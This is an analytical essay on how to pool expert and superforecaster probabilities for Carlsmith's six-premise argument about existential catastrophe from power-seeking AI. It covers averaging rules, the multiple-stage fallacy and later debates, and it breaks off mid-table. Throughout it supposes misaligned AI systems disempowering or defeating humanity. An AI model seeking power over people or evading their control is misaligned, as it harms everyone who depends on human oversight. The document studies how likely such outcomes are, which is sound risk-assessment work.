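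## Pooling each premise before multiplying

Premise-first pooling combines the reviewers' answers to each premise, then multiplies the six pooled numbers. It gives 5.6% with the arithmetic rule, 9.6% with the median and 4.6% with geometric odds. For the same reviewers, multiplying each person's own answers first and then pooling the products, a form of final-answer pooling, gives 11.2%, 3.5% and 1.3% respectively.

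The comparison includes only the nine reviewers who gave a separate probability for all six premises, which excludes Soares, Wallace and Anonymous 2. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities gives 43.5% for Kokotajlo, 30.0% for Lifland, 11.4% for Levinstein, 9.0% for Nanda, 3.5% for Tarsney, 2.3% for Anonymous 1, 0.52% for Aschenbrenner, 0.41% for Garfinkel and 0.00002% for Thorstad.

| | Arithmetic | Median | Geometric odds |
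|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 61.9% | 65% | 63.8% |
| Incentives | 67.2% | 80% | 70.4% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 52.2% | 65% | 39.1% |
| High-Impact Failures | 57.6% | 63% | 59.6% |
| Disempowerment | 53.3% | 50% | 48.8% |
| Catastrophe | 83.8% | 90% | 90.4% |
| **Premise-first: product of the six rows above** | **5.6%** | **9.6%** | **4.6%** |
| **Final-answer: pool of the nine chain products** | **11.2%** | **3.5%** | **1.3%** |

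Pooling each premise before multiplying, instead of pooling the final answers, halves the arithmetic result but nearly triples the median, which moves from the middle of the three figures to the top. The highest figure is then only about twice the lowest, down from about eight times.

The closer agreement comes from the range of the numbers being pooled and is not a sign of greater accuracy. All but two of the 54 separate answers are at least 10%, and the three rules give fairly similar results for moderate probabilities. The chain products run from 43.5% down to one in five million, and the rules give very different results across such a wide range.

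### Why averaging first gives a lower figure

Take two premises, and let reviewer i give them probabilities xᵢ and yᵢ. Call the averages across reviewers x̄ and ȳ, and write each answer as the average plus a deviation:

xᵢ = x̄ + aᵢ and yᵢ = ȳ + bᵢ

The reviewer's product is then

xᵢyᵢ = x̄ȳ + x̄bᵢ + ȳaᵢ + aᵢbᵢ

The deviations from an average add up to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when we average over all the reviewers:

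average of xᵢyᵢ = x̄ȳ + average of aᵢbᵢ

The last term is the covariance of the two sets of answers. It is positive when people who give above-average answers on one premise tend to do so on the other. In that case, the average of the products is higher than the product of the averages.

For example, the reviewers' average probabilities for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment are 52.2% and 53.3%, which multiply to 27.8%. Multiplying each reviewer's two probabilities and then averaging the products gives 35.3%, so the covariance is 7.5 percentage points. The correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.91, or 0.86 without Thorstad.

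Most of the other pairs of premises are also positively correlated, though less strongly. The only exceptions among the fifteen pairs are Timelines with Incentives, Timelines with High-Impact Failures, and Incentives with Catastrophe. Nine people are too few to say much about any one of the weaker correlations. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates are above average on all six premises, while Garfinkel's are below average on all but Incentives.

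For a longer chain, the same identity applies at each step, with the product so far in place of x. The table shows both calculations at each step. Its "weighted average" column weights each reviewer's answer by the probability that reviewer gave to all the earlier premises holding.

| Premise | Simple average | Weighted average | Product of simple averages so far | Average of reviewers' products so far |
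|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Incentives | 67.2% | 64.1% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 52.2% | 61.6% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| High-Impact Failures | 57.6% | 66.1% | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| Disempowerment | 53.3% | 73.7% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| Catastrophe | 83.8% | 94.0% | 5.6% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the weighted averages gives exactly the final-answer figure of 11.2%, so the two orders differ in how much weight each reviewer gets on the later premises. Simple averages give each of the nine reviewers 11% of the weight on Disempowerment. Final-answer pooling gives Kokotajlo and Lifland 59% between them, because they thought it quite likely that the earlier premises would all hold, and gives Thorstad 0.003%.

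There is a good argument for this shift in weight. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who want to know whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks it very likely that she won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. If the group averages their opinions and then updates on the news, this reweighting happens automatically, because each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to what happened.

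If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, as the Disempowerment question supposes, Kokotajlo and Lifland would have been right about four premises that, by Thorstad's answers, were extremely unlikely to all be true. It then seems reasonable to give their estimates of what would happen next more weight than his. But someone could foresee the damage and still misjudge people's ability to recover from it, and a simple average allows for this.

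Because of this shift, averaging people's views before they learn something can give a different result from averaging them afterwards. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, lists this among the standard objections to averaging. If all nine reviewers learned that the first four premises were true, averaging their new views on Disempowerment with equal weights would give 53.3%. Averaging their full views first and then updating the average gives 73.7%. The racehorse example suggests that equal weights are the mistake here, at least when the reviewers' earlier predictions differed so much.

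### Does averaging invent a connection?

Averaging can create a correlation between claims that everyone considers unrelated. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example in which two people both treat two events as independent. One gives both events 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. Their average probability that both events happen is 36.5%, but multiplying their average probabilities for each event gives only 35.75%. The gap of 0.75 percentage points is the covariance, and it comes entirely from their disagreement.

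Averaging two people's probabilities preserves this kind of independence only if they agree on the probability of at least one of the events or one of them gets all the weight. In 1977, the philosopher Robert Laddaga considered this a serious defect because he thought people usually have theoretical reasons for treating events as independent.

Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* that independence is often a numerical coincidence. Someone's probabilities for a horse race might make "horse a or b wins" independent of "horse b or c wins", but that person would hardly care about preserving this. Lehrer and Wagner concluded that losing such independence is "nothing to get excited about", though they accepted that it can matter in cases such as repeated trials.

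Other pooling rules have the same problem. Pennock and Wellman cite a 1987 proof by Christian Genest and Carl Wagner that, with five or more possible outcomes, the only rules in a broad class that preserve every shared judgement of independence are those that always adopt the same person's probabilities.

This objection is weak against pooling the final answers here. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, so the reviewers did not have to treat the premises as independent. Their disagreements also seem to reflect broader views about how hard advanced AI would be to control. Averaging each premise first discards that pattern, because multiplying the averages gives the same result as averaging the products of every possible combination of the nine reviewers' answers, including combinations that use Kokotajlo's answers for some premises and Thorstad's for others.

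### Medians and the discursive dilemma

Suppose a town will repair its roads only if the roads are important, the weather is suitable and the money is available. One fifth of voters deny only the first claim, another fifth deny only the second, and another fifth deny only the third. Each claim then has 80% support, so the repairs would be approved if the town voted on each claim separately. But only 40% of voters accept all three claims, so a single vote on whether to repair the roads would fail.

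This is the discursive dilemma, a problem in the theory of how groups combine judgements. Each premise of an argument can have majority support while a majority rejects the conclusion.

Something very similar happens with the reviewers' medians. On each premise, at least five of the nine reviewers gave a probability at or above the median, but only Kokotajlo and Lifland did so on all six. The medians multiply to 9.6%, and six reviewers have chain products below that.

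The reason is that the reviewers doubted different premises. Anonymous 1 doubted High-Impact Failures, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel doubted Timelines, and Nanda gave Incentives only 50%. A minority's doubts barely affect the median on a single premise, however strong they are. But most reviewers strongly doubted at least one premise, which lowered the product of their own estimates.

With yes-or-no votes, the dilemma can only run in this direction, because anyone who accepts the conclusion must also accept every premise. Probabilities allow the reverse as well. Suppose three people give two premises the following probabilities:

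- 90% and 90%
- 90% and 40%
- 40% and 90%

Both medians are 90%, and they multiply to 81%, but the median of the three products is 36%. If the first person instead gives 40% for both premises, the medians multiply to 16%, while the median of the products is still 36%. A product of medians can therefore overstate or understate the middle person's view, and this is also true of a product of the superforecasters' medians.

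### Geometric means and the missing probability

Covariance makes no difference to a geometric mean of probabilities. For two premises and n people,

(x₁y₁ × … × xₙyₙ)^(1/n) = (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) × (y₁ × … × yₙ)^(1/n)

so pooling before or after multiplying gives the same answer. For the nine reviewers it is 1.2% in either order.

These geometric means don't form a consistent set of probabilities. Applying the rule to the reviewers' probabilities of *no* catastrophe gives 87.4%. Adding the 1.2% probability of catastrophe gives 88.6%, but the two should sum to 100%.

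The geometric-odds rule corrects this. Let G be the geometric mean of the probabilities that something happens, and H the geometric mean of the probabilities that it doesn't. The pooled probability is

G / (G + H)

The sum G + H equals 1 if everyone agrees and is less than 1 if anyone disagrees, so dividing by it raises the result. Final-answer pooling makes this correction once, which raises the result from 1.2% to 1.3%. Premise-first pooling makes it six times, once for each premise. The corrections are largest for the two premises the reviewers disagreed about most, multiplying Alignment Difficulty by 1.48 and Disempowerment by 1.54. They multiply the other premises by between 1.10 and 1.22. Together, the six corrections raise the result by a factor of 3.9, from 1.2% to 4.6%.

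The premise-first figure can never be lower than the final-answer figure under this rule. For two premises, its divisor is

(G₁ + H₁)(G₂ + H₂) = G₁G₂ + (G₁H₂ + H₁G₂ + H₁H₂)

The part in brackets adds the geometric means for the three ways the conclusion can fail. The geometric mean of a sum is never smaller than the sum of the geometric means. Final-answer pooling adds the three together before taking the geometric mean, so it divides by a number at least as large as the part in brackets. The same argument works for six premises.

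Elkin and Pettigrew describe a related difficulty. Two people both give a 50% chance of no rain, but they disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy. Their geometric pool for no rain is 50% if the forecast distinguishes only rain from no rain, but 52% if it also separates light rain from heavy rain.

We can similarly choose how to divide the chain's outcomes. The final-answer pool uses two, catastrophe and no catastrophe. We could instead use seven: the chain fails at the first premise, at the second, and so on to the sixth, or every premise holds. A geometric pool over these seven outcomes puts the probability of catastrophe at 1.8%. It gives Catastrophe the same 90.4% as the premise-first calculation, but lowers Timelines from 63.8% to 52%.

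The pooled estimate for Timelines falls because the reviewers disagree so much about the later premises. That disagreement shrinks the geometric mean of every outcome in which APS systems arrive, but not that of the outcome in which they don't, because that outcome doesn't involve the later premises. Pennock and Wellman explain that, in general, this kind of pool lets us combine people's answers to the last conditional question separately, but the pooled answers to earlier questions also depend on the answers to later ones.

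### The number of steps changes the answer

The result of premise-first pooling also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. The next table joins neighbouring premises before pooling, while keeping every reviewer's chain product the same. The three-step version joins them in pairs, and the two-step version joins the first three and the last three.

| Number of steps pooled separately | Arithmetic | Median | Geometric odds |
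|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 5.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Three | 5.9% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two | 7.3% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| One | 11.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The reviewers' views are the same in each of these rows. Carlsmith himself tried a three-premise version, and it would be strange if the choice between three premises and six could change the group's median from 5.1% to 9.6%.

The order of the questions can also matter. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, averaging two people's probabilities for one event, and for a second event given the first, then multiplying the averages, puts the chance of both at 30%. Starting with the second event gives 33.3%, even though the two people's beliefs are the same. This is less of a problem for Carlsmith's report than the number of steps, because his premises have a natural order, in that people must be able to build a system before it can do damage.

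A better pooling rule would not remove the conflict. Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule that pools each conditional probability separately must give results that depend on the order of the questions, overrule people who agree completely, or make one person a dictator.

### Which order to prefer

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, argue that a group should pool its opinions on the premises first, because people judge simple claims first and use those judgments to assess combinations of claims. Agreement on a combination can also be "spurious" if people reach it for incompatible reasons. Pooling final answers treats Wallace and Anonymous 1 as identical because both stated 2%, even though they doubted different premises.

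Working premise by premise also lets us give people more weight on the premises they know most about. For example, we could give AI forecasters more weight on Timelines, and philosophers more weight on whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. We can also use incomplete answers. Adding Wallace's five premise probabilities and Soares's figure for Timelines raises the arithmetic result only slightly, from 5.6% to 5.8%.

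But Dietrich and List have in mind claims such as "it will rain", which someone can judge without first supposing anything else. To judge most of Carlsmith's premises, a reviewer must first suppose that earlier ones are true. A reviewer who sets a high bar for alignment being "much harder" may think that premise unlikely, but expect terrible failures if it is true. A reviewer with a lower bar may think the premise likely, but expect less severe failures. Both views can be sensible, but combining the second reviewer's estimate for alignment with the first reviewer's estimate for failures gives a set of estimates that neither would accept.

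Dietrich and List also prove that, under certain conditions, premise-based pooling must use averages. This doesn't help to choose a rule here, because their theorems concern the probabilities of events and most answers on Carlsmith's form are conditional probabilities.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives a different reason to look beyond the final answers. In its example, a man asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The answers about extraterrestrials may convince him to ignore one of the experts completely, which he couldn't have known to do from the answers about residence alone. Anonymous 2's strange answer on Catastrophe was similarly useful because it alerted Carlsmith to a possible misreading. This is a good reason to examine a reviewer's answers on the premises before deciding how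 much to trust the reviewer, but doing so doesn't require pooling each premise separately.

Premise-first pooling doesn't reliably reduce the influence of extreme reviewers either. Removing Thorstad's estimates raises the average from 5.6% to 7.8%, a larger change than removing Kokotajlo's, which lowers it to 4.0%. Thorstad's answers of 0.1% and 0.5% lower the averages for two premises, and those averages then scale down everyone else's answers to the other premises.

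Pooling final answers summarizes the nine reviewers' views of the overall risk better than pooling each premise first. It uses combinations of answers that a reviewer gave, and it doesn't depend on how many steps Carlsmith chose. Pooling premises first would make more sense if the reviewers' errors on different premises were unrelated, but the 0.91 correlation between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment makes that hard to believe.

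## Reviewers whose overall estimate does not follow from their premises

Kokotajlo put the overall chance of catastrophe at 65%, but his probabilities for the six premises multiply to 43.5%. The other eleven reviewers' overall estimates are all within a percentage point of what their premises imply.

| Reviewer | Stated final | Chain product |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | above 77% | 76.7% (three steps) |
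| Kokotajlo | 65% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 12% | 11.4% |
| Nanda | 9% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 2% | at most 1.7% (no figure for Catastrophe) |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.52% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| Anonymous 2 | below 0.001% | below 0.0005% (no figure for Alignment Difficulty) |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.000022% |

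The reviewers' overall estimates closely match the products of their premises, probably because most reviewers simply multiplied. Lifland wrote out his multiplication in full, and Garfinkel's result of 0.4% surprised him. The overall estimates are therefore a poor check on the premises. A better check would have been to ask reviewers for the overall risk before they saw it split into steps.

Replacing Kokotajlo's 65% with the product of his premise probabilities lowers the arithmetic pool from 16.8% to 15.0% and the geometric-odds pool from 1.28% to 1.19%. The median stays at 2.75%. Using the product for every reviewer who has one gives an arithmetic pool of 14.9%, a median of 2.9% and a geometric-odds pool of 1.2%, so nearly all of the change in the arithmetic and geometric-odds pools comes from Kokotajlo.

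The gap exists because Kokotajlo thinks that multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps tends to give too low an answer. If he is right, Carlsmith's 5% and most of the estimates in the table are probably too low as well.

### Why Kokotajlo and Soares distrust the product

Kokotajlo gave two reasons for setting his overall estimate above the product of his premise probabilities. One was the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by splitting a claim into many steps and underestimating the probability of each. The other was that deferring even a little to more pessimistic people should raise the estimate.

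Carlsmith sketched an argument of the second kind in his replies to Soares. It depends on only two questions, whether human-level AI will arrive by 2070 and how likely it is that the pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are right about what happens next. Suppose someone takes Carlsmith's 65% for the first, gives the pessimists a one-in-five chance, and reads them as predicting catastrophe with 90% probability. The risk is then about 12%, more than twice Carlsmith's figure, even before adding any risk if the pessimists are wrong. These inputs are illustrative, but none is outlandish.

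The form excluded other routes to catastrophe, so Kokotajlo could not reach 65% by adding them. He must think that some of his premise probabilities are too low. Raising Alignment Difficulty from 75% to 100% would bring his product only to 58%. If he kept 77% for Timelines, he would need to average about 97% on the other five premises to reach 65%. Those answers would be much bolder than the ones he gave, although not bolder than Soares's.

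To test himself, Soares quickly filled in all six of Carlsmith's premises in addition to making his own three-step estimate. His probabilities were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, compared with 77% from the three steps. He had predicted that the longer version would come out lower, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. The drop is small, though, and comes from one person who expected it.

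Lifland's estimate for AI catastrophe by any route is higher, at 35 to 40%, because he thought the premises missed some cases, such as people deploying systems that don't look attractive to deploy.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named the fallacy in 2016. His main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

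The entry acknowledges that one surprising nomination does not show that 2% was a bad forecast. Its criticism concerns the last two stages. A candidate who has won four contests he was expected to lose is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so he should be a favourite in the fifth. Correcting only those two stages would have raised Silver's forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still low. Any remaining error would be in the first four stages.

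The fallacy combines three mistakes. The first is failing to take the earlier steps fully into account. Suppose three steps towards disaster all depend on whether the world is badly prepared, and there is a 50% chance that it is. In a badly prepared world each step happens with 90% probability, and in a well-prepared world with 10%. Beforehand, each step has a 50% chance. But once the first has happened, the world is probably badly prepared, so the second has an 82% chance, and after that the third has 89%:

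0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%

Someone who uses 50% for every step gets 12.5%. Someone who conditions on the earlier steps, but adjusts only half as far as they should, gets 23%, so a person can know the chain rule and still get the wrong overall estimate.

Soares thinks Carlsmith's later premises have this problem. He argues that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so anyone who assumes that much damage should expect everyone to be killed. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a higher figure for Disempowerment. Raising it from 40% to 60% would increase his overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.7%, and Kokotajlo's 95% would increase it to 12.2%. Carlsmith also agreed that uncertainty should shrink in the later steps, but he doubted that all the premises are correlated. For example, how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with when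 advanced AI arrives.

The second mistake is a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. If people drift towards 50% on every question, their overall estimate after n steps moves towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two numbers, and worried that the format had produced the 5%.

The reviewers' answers give this worry some support. The nine reviewers with full chains gave 36 answers to the first four premises, none above 90%. But the format did not determine the results, since the products of their answers still differ enormously. Carlsmith's own six answers have a geometric mean of 61%, and even his three-premise version came out far below 12.5%, though this is a weak check.

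The third mistake is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, which never took place because Trump had won enough delegates. In Carlsmith's chain, AI might cause a catastrophe even if Incentives or Alignment Difficulty is false. Soares was mainly thinking of systems that people deploy by accident, along with odd violations of the conditions.

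Carlsmith's "percentage point or two" for such routes looks reasonable on his own numbers. He gives a 31% chance to a world in which people have strong incentives to build APS systems but alignment is not much harder than misalignment. In a world where alignment is much harder, his last three premises imply a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the easier world is a quarter as dangerous, it adds 1.9 percentage points. The easier world would have to be more than 60% as dangerous to bring the total to 10%. Carlsmith doesn't believe it is that dangerous, though a reader who expects people to fail even at easy alignment, as Soares does, could.

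### Experiments on splitting a judgement

The entry on the fallacy gives examples but no experiments. Psychologists have tested each component of the fallacy, but not with a chain of six conditional questions about a new technology.

*Updating: Learning versus supposing* (Jiaying Zhao and colleagues, 2012) compared people who learned that something had happened with people who only supposed it. In three experiments, supposing changed people's other probabilities less than learning did. This is direct evidence for the first mistake, because Carlsmith's reviewers had to suppose all the earlier premises.

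In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people lean towards dividing probability equally among the options a question brings to mind. They asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the coming week, which suggests two options, and others how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. People gave higher answers to the first wording. Each of Carlsmith's premises is a question with two options, so this bias would pull answers towards 50%, as Soares feared. It would also raise a very doubtful reviewer's answers.

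The classic work on omitted routes is *Fault Trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, including battery, fuel and ignition trouble, and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of its branches, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. Their figure for "all other problems" should therefore have been 46.8%, but it was only 14.0%.

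Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) developed a general account of such results in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge a description by how much evidence it brings to mind, which they called its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

and spelling out the ways in which something could happen usually increases its support. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure went from 32% to 53%.

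Carlsmith's form has reviewers consider one path to catastrophe and judge, at each of six steps, whether events might leave it. Each step describes another way to avoid catastrophe. If catastrophe has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, the judged risk is 10%. If describing the ways to avoid catastrophe raises the 9 to 14, the judged risk falls to 6.7%, although reviewers have learned nothing new. A form that listed six different ways for AI to destroy humanity would probably raise the estimates instead.

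These experiments make it plausible that Carlsmith's format lowered the reviewers' estimates. We cannot infer from them by how much, and they do not show that an unsplit question would have given better answers.

### In defence of splitting

People also make mistakes when they judge a combination of events as a whole. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The single draw is the better bet, with a 50% chance of winning against 48%. People seem to start from the 90% and not reduce it enough for the seven draws, and writing out the steps corrects that.

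This is close to Carlsmith's main reply. He accepts that the number of steps can bias an estimate, but thinks leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you is making several claims, and ought to multiply their probabilities. Other claims look like a list only because somebody chose to divide them. Carlsmith thinks a good argument divides a claim where it really has separate parts, and makes any common cause of those parts a separate premise. He thinks three parts are close to the minimum here, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

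Jeff Kaufman had defended the method earlier in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's step-by-step estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he had looked for other routes to revival. He gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, less than 0.1%. He added that he was not a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the estimate must be for him to sign up.

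He did concede that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising steps succeed. His first version also had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He cited businesses as evidence that the method can work, since they estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step. But those businesses can measure each rate on thousands of visitors and correct it. Carlsmith's reviewers had no such data, so the comparison supports multiplying the probabilities more than it supports the probabilities they used.

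*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overrating the probability of each. Adding up the probabilities makes the overestimate worse, because some routes may occur together. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%, not 100%. The essay's author rarely sees anyone write out such a sum. More often, people just call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit.

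### Which outcome needs more to go right

Carlsmith's appendix also reframes his argument in terms of the ways humanity could avoid catastrophe. Soares did not think this helped, because humanity still needs only one of them to work. With six ways at 50% each, the probability of survival is 63 in 64. He wanted to see an argument in which survival required several things to all go right. In his example, to be alive in 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival.

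Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers. Carlsmith found the exercise useful but questioned whether survival really needs all three. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and people might succeed in less than 20 years. If humanity survives half the time when at least one condition fails, and always when they all hold, its chance is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.50 = 61%

The 22.5% is correct only if the outcome requires every condition. Carlsmith's list comes closer to meeting this requirement, because almost any scenario in which AI disempowers humanity includes his last three premises. Disempowerment could more easily happen without his second and third.

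Lifland made a better case that survival requires a lot to go right. He compared the future of AI to a board game, in which players try to reach positions where they are likely to win, not just avoid losing on the next turn. Humanity might be in such a position if the leading developers had agreed to slow down, safe systems policed dangerous ones, and researchers had made great progress on alignment. Until then, every new developer adds to the risk. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that none of them does is only 36%.

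The premises already allow for this, since they concern whether *some* deployed systems will cause disaster. Lifland accepted that Carlsmith's framing "should technically be fine", but worried that readers picture one system or one company, and so don't give the very high probabilities that the presence of many developers would justify. Carlsmith agreed that the world must reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems, but thought that asking about good futures in general would bring in misuse, other existential risks and merely mediocre outcomes. Lifland replied that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking which are ideal. He seems right, and his own premises reflect this, with 90% for High-Impact Failures and 80% for Disempowerment.

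### The 2025 dispute over Incentives

In 2025 the argument resumed in the comments on the LessWrong post *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. Yudkowsky cited Carlsmith's 5% estimate as a multiple-stage fallacy and said Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff had favoured conclusions that sounded moderate.

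Another commenter called this "false as stated". The 80% is for strong incentives to build systems that meet all three parts of the APS definition, which is a much narrower claim. This commenter would have said 90%, or perhaps 95%, with the remainder for the possibility that some other design proves more competitive by the time people can build APS systems. A third participant offered to bet against the 90% and suggested annual spending of more than $1 billion as the test. The defender replied that "strong incentives" meant something much larger.

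The defender nevertheless agreed that the report commits the fallacy, since AI could take over without strong incentives to build APS systems. But the Incentives premise explains little of the low total. Setting it to 100% raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 6.4%, and so does assuming that AI would be just as dangerous without the incentives. Most of the reduction comes from Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, at 40% each, which the participants hardly discussed.

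Some commenters thought the report's mistake was obvious in hindsight, just as mathematicians may find the hole in a proof only after someone produces a counterexample. Others objected that hindsight makes many hard questions look easy. Events up to 2025 could count against Carlsmith's figures for Timelines and Incentives, but they provided little evidence about whether powerful systems would go on to disempower humanity.

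### The 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, set out a new chain of probabilities in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed five ways humanity might avoid extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Risk remaining if it fails |
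|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training prevents catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near-disaster leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He still considered a 2.6% risk outrageous and higher than his readers' chance of dying in a car crash. His chain has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

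Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate makes all three mistakes. Adelstein had already said that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier steps, and that people also err in the other direction by forgetting to multiply. Harms answered that saying this does not guarantee that Adelstein did it. He objected in particular to Adelstein's advice to take an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general estimate that ignores the details. Using that method, someone could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, find each estimate reasonable, and end up with a 63% chance of extinction.

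His most specific objection concerns the near-disaster. For that step to save humanity, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of these five things has an 80% chance, the step works 33% of the time, not 60%. Changing that number raises Adelstein's total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

The two alignment steps matter at least as much. If ordinary training has failed to prevent catastrophic misalignment, the problem is probably harder than Adelstein expected, yet he gives the next set of methods the same 70% chance of success. Lowering that chance to 40% would double his overall estimate to 5.2%. He gives reasons for optimism about those methods, including tools for reading an AI's internal states and help from AI with the research, but Harms thinks several of these reasons repeat the case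 for the previous step.

Harms's complaint about omitted routes is weaker. Harms mentions people using AI to kill, and a gradual loss of control in which humans fall behind without open conflict. Adelstein's 2.6% covered only misaligned AI, but he had separately put the chance of extinction or disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8%. Gradual loss of control is less clearly covered by either figure, so Harms has a point there.

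In the Doom Debates podcast episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (February 2026), the host again challenged Adelstein's estimate as a possible multiple-stage fallacy. Harms had suggested replacing the five steps with two, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if they do. Adelstein's figures imply 90% for the first and 97% for the second. Harms thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5% once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein could accept the 97%, but he would then have to defend it directly, without relying on four separate chances to escape doom.

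## The 21 superforecasters who answered the same questions

Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report in September 2022, using almost the same form as the twelve earlier reviewers. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 was about 0.25%, compared with 2.75% for the earlier group. By May 2023, after they had discussed the questions and more forecasters had joined, the median was 1%.

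The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project. When the exchange collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy took over the funding through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. Besides the review, the project included forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would arrive and whether it would ruin humanity's future. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023.

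Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Each forecaster first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own judgements. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for final changes and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

The form's one new question, about the multiple-stage fallacy, was whether multiplying the forecaster's answers gave a significantly different result from estimating the risk directly, and in which direction. This question came at the end of the form, so forecasters made the direct estimate just after working through six steps.

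### The individual answers

The table lists the September 2022 answers from the highest final estimate to the lowest, with three answers given in words at the bottom. The last column shows the product of each person's probabilities for the six premises.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated final | Chain product |
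|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 0.41% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 12% | 16.0% |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 98% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
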